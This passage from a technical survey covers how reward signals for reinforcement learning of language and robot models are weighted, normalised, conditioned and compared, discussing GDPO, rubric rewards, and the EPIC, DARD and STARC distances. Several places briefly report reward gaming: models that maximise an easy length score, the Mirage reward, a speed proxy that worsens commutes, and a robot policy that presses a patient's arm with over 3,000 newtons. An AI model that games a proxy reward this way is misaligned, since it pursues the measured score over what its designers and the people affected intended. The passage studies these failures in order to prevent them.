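Liu and colleagues tried to protect accuracy in the 7-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight on the length score from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of over-long answers on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25. They conclude that a model will maximise an easy score almost regardless of its weight.

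GRPO's standardisation also helps explain why changing the weights had little effect. If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, only the length score varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels its weight. A length score weighted 0.25 then produces the same advantages as one weighted 1. This can't be the full explanation, because GDPO applies the weights after standardising, and changing them barely affected its results either.

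Giving the length point only to correct answers worked better. Researchers call this *conditioning* one reward on another. A short correct answer then earns 2, a long correct answer earns 1, and any wrong answer earns 0. This reward is correctness × (1 + brevity), the same kind of product that makes style count only in correct answers.

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy on AIME | Over the length limit |
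|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length point for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length point for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length point for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length point for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO with the conditioned reward was the only version that beat the original model's accuracy. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers, as intended. Conditioning also removes the perverse result in the group of 16, where the long, right answer now gets +0.1 and a wrong, short one gets −1.9.

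On four sets of programming problems, again with a conditioned length reward, models trained with GDPO had test pass rates 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than models trained with GRPO. When Liu and colleagues added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but the models trained with GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer over-long answers on all four sets.

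In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) extended conditioning to whole rubrics. They label each criterion essential or additional. An answer earns nothing if it fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more essential criteria, so a good result on an additional criterion can't make up for an essential failure. Otherwise, the answer earns a weighted sum.

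Yu and colleagues also stretch each criterion's scores within a group of answers, because an automatic text comparison might give more than 0.9 both to an answer with one mistake and to an answer with ten. But stretching would also turn scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 into 0, 0.5 and 1, giving full credit to the best of three failures. They therefore limit the stretched scores to 0.5 when no answer in the group exceeds a set threshold. Their models averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points more on 15 vision-language tests than models trained only on a checkable final answer. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the scores are combined, because the other models were trained without a rubric.

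An image-captioning model can mention more of an image by rambling and make fewer mistakes by saying little, so caption length has to be limited in both directions. Ye and colleagues at Apple reward accuracy, coverage and writing quality, but set the writing score to zero if a caption is much longer or shorter than a reference caption. An earlier 3-billion-parameter model, trained to write captions useful for answering questions, gained 12.6 points on a question-answering test but lost 16.6 on a test of which captions a judge prefers, and its captions tripled in length. Apple's model of the same size, trained with GDPO on the three scores, gained 5.0 points on the first test and 30.2 on the second.

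### Freezing the spread before training

An exchange rate that comes from the scores' spread doesn't have to drift. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment*, describe how a team at the Chinese company Alibaba trains a medical assistant on rewards as different as yes/no format checks and the unbounded output of preference models. Before reinforcement learning begins, they sample many answers from the starting model and record the mean and standard deviation of each reward. They then use these same numbers at every training step:

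new score = (old score − starting mean) / starting standard deviation,

with the result clipped to between −5 and 5. Apart from the clipping, this is one fixed positive affine transformation for each score, so the exchange rates stay put while the model changes.

The rates are still arbitrary. If the starting model's safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and its helpfulness scores have one of 0.5, a raw unit of safety counts five times as much as a raw unit of helpfulness. A starting model with a different spread of scores could have led to a different rate. The designer can correct this with weights, and unlike with GDPO, the correction will hold throughout training.

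Xu and colleagues test the weights applied after the statistics, but don't compare frozen statistics with live ones. They first tried a rule that kept adjusting the weights until every score contributed an equal share of the total reward. Training oscillated because formatting improved quickly, so the rule cut its weight and raised the weight on medical reasoning, which the model could not yet learn. The model then lost the formatting it had learned, the rule raised that weight again, and the cycle repeated. Between steps 200 and 400, the model's use of image search collapsed.

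Their second rule multiplies each score's base weight by three factors. The first grows exponentially with the gap between the score's average and a target, the second rises when the average confidence in a score falls below one half, and the third lowers the weight of scores that closely track others. Senior physicians compared the two rules' answers to 100 difficult questions without knowing which rule had produced which answer. They preferred the second rule's answer 32 times and the first rule's 15 times. They found 9 severe errors in the second rule's answers and 21 in the first rule's.

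The second rule also changes the exchange rates during training, but deliberately and in a known direction. Applying the factor for the gap to the target is equivalent to maximising a function of the average score that flattens as the average approaches the target, by the same chain-rule argument that produces GRPO's arcsine.

### Punishing low scores

A curve on the average can miss a single terrible answer among many good ones, so some designers bend each answer's score before adding. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow their curve from economics, where an extra loaf of bread is worth less to someone who already has plenty. They choose a threshold for an acceptable score. In their preferred version, with a threshold of 0,

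new score = log(old score + 1) above 0, and 2 × old score below 0.

An answer that scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness has the same raw total, 1, as an answer that scores 0.5 on both. Applying the curve to harmlessness alone changes the totals to −1 and 0.91, respectively.

They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on Anthropic's preference data with a KL penalty. The judge compared each trained model with one trained on the raw sum. It was a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, according to the later version of the paper (Maura-Rivero and colleagues, 2026). The win rates below leave out ties, which made up more than half of the harmlessness comparisons.

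| Change to one of the two scores | Wins on harmlessness | Wins on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness: logarithm above 0, doubled below | 75% | 52% |
| Harmlessness: logarithm above 0 only | 88% | 7% |
| Harmlessness: doubled below 0 only | 65% | 60% |
| Helpfulness: add 3 | 75% | 52% |
| Helpfulness: add 5 | 47% | 57% |

The full curve appears to make the model much less harmful without making it less helpful. With the logarithm alone, the model mostly dodged questions.

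The last two rows undermine this reading. They come from the paper's appendix, where a wide search over the curve's parameters includes settings that only add a constant to every helpfulness score. Under a KL penalty, a constant cancels and can't change which policy is best. Yet adding 3 gave the same two win rates as the full curve, and adding 5 gave quite different ones. Chance may have caused these differences, or the constant may have changed the path of training, for example because the network that predicts rewards had to learn it first. Either way, the experiment can't distinguish the curve's benefit from that of adding a constant, which leaves the goal unchanged. The argument for punishing low scores may still be right, but it needs support from repeated runs.

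### When a judge is surer about some criteria

Rubrics add another source of unequal weights. A language-model judge can score a criterion by its log-probability of answering "yes" minus its log-probability of answering "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's *gain* as its average score for answers that satisfy it minus its average score for answers that don't. If the judge is more confident about spelling than about tone, spelling has a larger gain and counts for more in the total, even when the designer gives both the same weight. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as judge, the average gain was about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

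Fan and colleagues call an answer better if it satisfies more criteria. They then split the difference in reward between two answers, X and Y, into three terms that add up exactly:

reward of X − reward of Y = base signal + gain imbalance + noise.

With K equally weighted criteria, the base signal is the average gain times the number of criteria X satisfies beyond the number Y satisfies, divided by K. The imbalance term uses each criterion's gain minus the average gain. It sums these differences over the criteria that only X satisfies, subtracts their sum over the criteria that only Y satisfies, and divides the result by K. The noise is the remainder, which arises because individual scores vary around their averages.

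Suppose three criteria have gains of 36, 12 and 12, which average 20. X satisfies the second and third, and Y satisfies only the first. The base signal puts X ahead by 20/3 ≈ 6.7, but the imbalance term is (−8 − 8 − 16)/3 ≈ −10.7. Y therefore scores 4 higher than X even without noise, although X satisfies twice as many criteria.

Misrankings are more common when the imbalance favours the worse answer. On PointRubric, a dataset with true labels for every criterion, the Mistral judge's average scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better answer and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

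Dividing each criterion's scores by its gain, the obvious remedy, made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it. The share of groups in perfect order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%, even though they calculated the gains from the true labels, which no developer would have during training. Dividing by a small gain also enlarges the noise. If scores vary by about 6 points on every criterion, the division turns that into 1/6 for a gain of 36 and 1/2 for a gain of 12. The criteria on which the judge has the lowest confidence then contribute three times as much noise as the one on which it has the highest.

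GDPO carries a similar risk when the scores come from a judge. If every answer in a group satisfies a criterion, the variation in the scores for that criterion is mostly noise, and standardising makes this noise as large as the real differences on other criteria.

Fan and colleagues propose *dual-centre clipping*, which limits extreme scores without equalising the gains. It pools a group's scores across all answers and criteria, then splits them into a low and a high cluster to minimise the total distance from each score to its cluster's median. It then clips every score to the range between the two medians and averages as usual.

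| | Scores | Average | Scores clipped to −10 and 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, which satisfies the second and third criteria | −12, 8, 9 | 1.7 | −10, 8, 9 | 2.3 |
| Y, which satisfies only the first | 30, −10, −9 | 3.7 | 9, −10, −9 | −3.3 |

Y had been ahead only because of the score of 30. Clipping removes most of that lead and puts X first.

The next table shows the percentage of groups in perfect order on two datasets, PointRubric and RubricHub-6. RubricHub-6 has 16 criteria per prompt, and its labels come from a model instead of people.

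| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Equal gains | Yes/no verdicts | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30 | 70.26 | 31.41 | 77.22 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 2.30 | 16.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89 | 79.14 | 62.83 | 85.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 17.17 | 42.12 |

Yes/no verdicts did badly largely because they create many ties. An ordinal method, which keeps only the order of the answers on each criterion, did worse than raw scores in three of the four settings.

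Clipping brings modest gains, and not in every case. On a separate PointRubric test set, where the target order weighted some criteria three times as heavily as others, clipping with equal weights raised the Mistral judge's result from 75.82% to 80.23% but lowered the Qwen judge's from 81.57% to 81.00%. The lower limit contributes little, since clipping only from above put 1,004 of 1,964 groups in perfect order, compared with 1,007 with both limits.

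The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that had 31 or 32 criteria each. On WritingBench, where scores run from 10 to 100, the model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw averages and 52.2 after training on clipped ones. These scores are means over three runs, which varied by far less than the gap between the two methods.

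### Treating a rubric as an exam

Examiners have long faced a related problem, because two students can answer the same number of questions correctly and still differ in ability. *Item response theory* gives each question a difficulty and a *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat each criterion as a question and an answer's quality as the ability. The chance that an answer of quality z satisfies a criterion is

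Φ(discrimination × (z − difficulty)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The reward is the most probable quality given all the judge's verdicts and a bell-shaped prior centred on 0. A network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from its text, and training keeps updating these predictions as the model improves.

If a rubric has two criteria with difficulties of 0 and 2, both with a discrimination of 1, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, an answer that satisfies only the easier criterion gets a reward of about 0.43. One that satisfies only the harder criterion gets about 0.61. A plain count would score them equally. These rewards assume a normal curve. Yazdani and colleagues prove that with a logistic curve, difficulty has no effect on the order, so the two answers would tie.

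Training Qwen3.5-4B with the new reward on four sets of prompts, mostly medical and scientific, led to answers that satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria than training with ordinary weighted sums did. The answers also scored 1.7 points higher on those weighted sums, even though the comparison runs were trained on them directly. On two other models, the differences in criteria satisfied were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so the evidence for higher quality is weak.

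The evidence that the method reduces judging is more convincing. The estimates of difficulty and discrimination also indicate which criteria would be most informative about the current answers. By judging only those, Yazdani and colleagues halved the number of criteria and came within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. Ordinary GRPO lost 2.3 points when using a random half of the criteria.

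Discrimination measures how much a verdict indicates about quality, not how much the criterion matters. The method also assumes that better answers are more likely to satisfy every criterion. This assumption is reasonable when all the criteria in a rubric test whether a scientific explanation is sound. It fails for helpfulness and safety when a refusal is safe but unhelpful, because no single quality explains both verdicts. The designer then still has to decide how much weight to give each one relative to the other.

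## How can one check that a transformed reward still has the same target?

The numerical difference between the old and new rewards for the same behaviour is an unreliable check. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly but keeps all policies in the same order. A reward that never exceeds 0.001 in size is numerically very close to its own negative, yet the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

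Rewards that agree almost everywhere can still produce different behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) constructs an example in which a simulated point has to travel round a wall to a goal. Its "Mirage" reward matches the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the real goal. A policy trained on the true reward earned a true return of −5.19, while one trained on Mirage earned a true return of −30.4.

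Training a policy on the new reward and observing its behavior takes a lot of compute, and a bad result may come from the training procedure rather than the reward. A good result can also mislead. Suppose people prefer place A to B and B to C, but the new reward ranks them A, C, B. A robot trained on either reward goes to A, so the error appears only when something blocks the way to A and the robot heads for C instead of B.

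### Removing the differences that don't matter

Gleave and colleagues instead compare the rewards directly, after removing shaping and scale. Their measure, *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first replaces the reward for moving from state s to s′ by action a with

R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters inside R stand for states and actions drawn at random. Shaping lowers both R(s, a, s′) and R(s, A, S′) by the potential of s, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. The potential of s′ cancels in the same way. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 for a perfect match, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

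EPIC draws states independently, so it compares rewards on impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward model has not been trained on such moves and may give them any number. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces *DARD*, a measure that draws the next states from a model of the environment. DARD works badly where neighbouring moves all earn nearly the same reward, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison.

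### STARC

EPIC and DARD remove shaping but not redistribution, the other change that can alter rewards without altering any policy's rank. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of three-step measures from Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), removes both.

1. Put each reward in a *canonical form*, a standard version shared by all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution. One way is to pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, and let V(s) be its expected return from state s. The canonical reward is the average, over possible next states, of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′).
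2. Divide the canonical reward by its size, for example the square root of its sum of squares. If it is zero everywhere, leave it alone.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

The canonical reward in the first step is the advantage of each action over the fixed policy. Averaging over next states removes any redistribution of reward among them. Shaping subtracts the potential of s from V(s), and this change cancels the shaping term in the advantage.

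By the policy-ordering theorem, only scaling, shaping and redistribution keep all policies in order, so a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues also link larger distances to *regret*, the true return lost by following the wrong reward. Take any two policies such that the new reward ranks the second at least as high as the first. Moving from the first to the second loses at most

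U × (best true return − worst true return) × distance,

and for some pair of policies the loss is at least L times the same product. The positive constants U and L depend on the environment and the chosen measure, but not on the two rewards. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other measure with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

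EPIC gives only an upper limit on regret, and that limit grows with the size of the rewards instead of the range of returns. If all policies' returns lie within 1 of each other, knowing that regret is below 50 rules nothing out. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can give a lower limit that holds in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the system does, all policies earn the same expected return from rewards for reaching states, so optimizing one such reward instead of a very different one causes no regret. STARC avoids this problem because it measures distance for a specific environment.

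### A one-step example

Suppose a robot chooses once among three actions with rewards of 0, 4 and 10. With a random fixed policy, the canonical form is simply each reward minus the mean, 4.67, which gives −4.67, −0.67 and 5.33. The sum of squares is 50.67 and its square root is 7.12. Dividing by this gives

−0.66, −0.09, 0.75.

Multiplying the rewards by ten gives a mean of 46.7 and a size of 71.2, so the result is the same three numbers and the distance is 0. Capping the rewards at 5 gives 0, 4 and 5, with a mean of 3. Subtracting it leaves −3, 1 and 2, whose size is 3.74, so the result is

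−0.80, 0.27, 0.53.

The differences from the original are 0.15, −0.36 and 0.21, and the square root of their summed squares is 0.44.

| New reward | Raw distance | STARC distance | Worst-case loss, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 40, 100 (multiplied by ten) | 96.9 | 0 | 0% |
| 0, 4, 5 (capped at 5) | 5.0 | 0.44 | 40% |
| 0, 4, 4 (capped at 4) | 6.0 | 0.63 | 60% |
| 0, −4, −10 (sign reversed) | 21.5 | 2.00 | 100% |

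The raw distance ranks the harmless copy as the worst of the four. The 40% comes from comparing two policies. One takes the best action 80% of the time and the worst action 20% of the time, and the other always takes the middle action. Their average true rewards are 8 and 4, but with the cap at 5 both average 4. An optimizer could therefore move from the first policy to the second and lose 4 of a possible 10 in true reward while its capped reward stays the same.

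Always taking the best action is still optimal under that cap, so a system trained to the optimum loses nothing. STARC is strict because it counts every pair of policies. It also does not account for penalties, so the copy multiplied by ten has a distance of 0, even though it would produce a very different policy with a KL penalty and a fixed β.

### How well the distances predict losses

Gleave and colleagues trained policies in the wall task on several learned rewards and on Mirage. They measured EPIC distances from the true reward on two samples of transitions, one from random movement and one from a mix of random and expert movement.

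| Reward used in training | Distance, random sample | Distance, mixed sample | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The distances predicted the returns of the three learned rewards, but on the random sample Mirage looked better than any of them because random movement rarely reached the false goal. The mixed sample exposed the problem because the expert went round the wall and the random moves then strayed from the expert's path.

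On Reacher, a simulated arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. It measured the reward fitted to preferences as slightly closer to the true reward than the one fitted to labels (0.165 against 0.182), but the policy trained on the preference reward scored 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the other. Wulfe and colleagues' DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference reward and 0.050 for the label reward.

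Skalse and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments of 32 states and 4 actions. They measured how well each distance between rewards correlated with the regret of optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC, or 0.873 when STARC used absolute values instead of squares. One alternative way of normalizing and comparing the rewards cut the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052, so these later steps can matter more than the choice of measure.

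These environments were small enough for exact calculation. On Reacher, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate STARC from samples. They estimated a distance of about 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance is 0, because noise adds to the estimate and never cancels. The order was still right, with the reversed reward furthest away at 1.71, but one can't use such an estimate to confirm that two rewards are equivalent.

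All three measures need a reference reward. This is a serious obstacle when the reward is learned, but a designer who transforms a reward already has the original. EPIC also needs the discount and a broad sample of transitions, and DARD needs a model of the environment. STARC requires trying actions in the environment and estimating the fixed policy's returns.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found less encouraging results when it measured EPIC distances for robot rewards that language models wrote as program code and revised over five rounds. These rewards were much closer to the benchmarks' own rewards than random ones were, but distance had almost no correlation with the benchmark score (−0.08 on one set of tasks and +0.08 on another). One possible reason is that the sample came only from competent policies, the kind of narrow sample that missed Mirage. Another is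 that each policy had a limited training budget, so an easily learned reward could score higher than a more faithful one, and EPIC does not measure how easy a reward is to learn.

### Rewards for language models

Most uses of these measures are still in robotics. For example, *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) used EPIC to show that fine-tuning brought image-based reward models closer to the true reward in every environment tested.

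The closest work on models that write text appears to be *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025). They trained a small language model over four rounds, each time fitting a new reward model to fresh preferences. They used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judges. Citing STARC, they rescaled both rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then compared the distributions of scores rather than the two scores for each answer. A reward that gives three answers 0, 4 and 10 has the same distribution as one that gives them 10, 4 and 0, so this method can detect disagreement but can't show that two rewards agree.

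A true STARC distance would be easy to estimate when each answer gets one reward. The prompt is the starting state and the answer is the only action, so the canonical form is the reward minus the average reward for that prompt. A team could sample answers from a fixed policy, subtract each prompt's average from the original and transformed rewards, divide each reward by its overall spread, and compare the results answer by answer. Each reward's divisor must be the same for all prompts, unlike GRPO's.

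### Ties, reversals and exchange rates

Simpler checks need only a set of held-out answers, with several for each prompt, scored under both rewards.

A transformation *ties* two answers to the same prompt if their rewards differed before it and are equal after it. The tie rate is the share of pairs with different original rewards that become tied. In the one-step example, a cap of 4 ties one pair in three and a cap of 5 ties none. The tie rate doesn't include near-ties, which can be just as harmful. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can order all answers perfectly and still make policy-gradient training arbitrarily slow, by giving almost the same reward to every answer the policy is likely to write. It is therefore also useful to record how much rewards vary among answers to the same prompt.

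One can count *reversals* by finding the share of pairs that the two rewards put in opposite orders, which is one minus the ranking accuracy. CARD, a method covered in "A Bird's-Eye View", runs a similar check before each training run. It scores stored attempts with the new reward and trains on that reward only if successes score above failures.

Counting the pairs of answers that the two rewards rank in opposite orders is useful for sums of scores and for learned rewards. But an increasing curve on a single reward never reverses a pair, so the count can miss a change in the target. For example, capping the reward at 5 creates no ties or reversals among answers that score 0, 4 and 10, but it lowers the average of an even chance of 0 or 10 from 5 to 2.5, which makes a certain 4 the better choice. The team can catch this by saving answers from several versions of the model and checking whether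 both rewards put the versions' average scores in the same order.

One can find an *exchange rate* between two scores by lowering one slightly for a typical answer and working out how much the other must rise to restore the total. Suppose a team divides its helpfulness and safety scores by their standard deviations, both 0.2, and adds them. A loss of 0.1 in safety then needs a gain of 0.1 in helpfulness. If the model becomes more uniformly safe and the standard deviation of safety falls to 0.05, the same loss needs a gain of 0.4. Someone then has to judge whether either trade is acceptable. If the scores are capped or transformed nonlinearly, one rate isn't enough because it differs between answers. The rate also can't show whether the safety score measures safety.

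None of these checks can find a fault in the original reward. In "A Bird's-Eye View", one policy scored well on the benchmark's own reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### What appears only after further training

Held-out answers come from the current model, so a check on them can miss problems that appear once training changes what the model writes. Suppose the rewards for its answers are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the designer caps them at 5. About two pairs of answers in a million tie at the cap, so the cap looks harmless. If training raises the mean of the uncapped rewards to 6, 71% of pairs tie.

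Rare behaviour is harder to anticipate. If the model exploits a flaw in one answer in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no example, but training may still make the exploit common. In a traffic simulation in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), for example, higher average speed went with shorter commutes in ordinary driving, so speed looked like a good substitute reward. A policy optimised for speed then did worse on the true reward than typical human drivers.

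Wolf and colleagues found that agreement between the two reward models changed during training. In every round, the gap between their reward distributions grew again once the policy had moved far from its starting point. In the first round, the larger reward model's average score eventually became negative.

A team can find some problems before training begins by running the checks on best-of-n winners. In the example with the cap, the best of 1,000 answers exceeds 5 about 74% of the time, so the ties would show up. But best-of-n can select only from answers that the current model already writes, so the team has to repeat the checks on new answers during training to catch the remaining problems.
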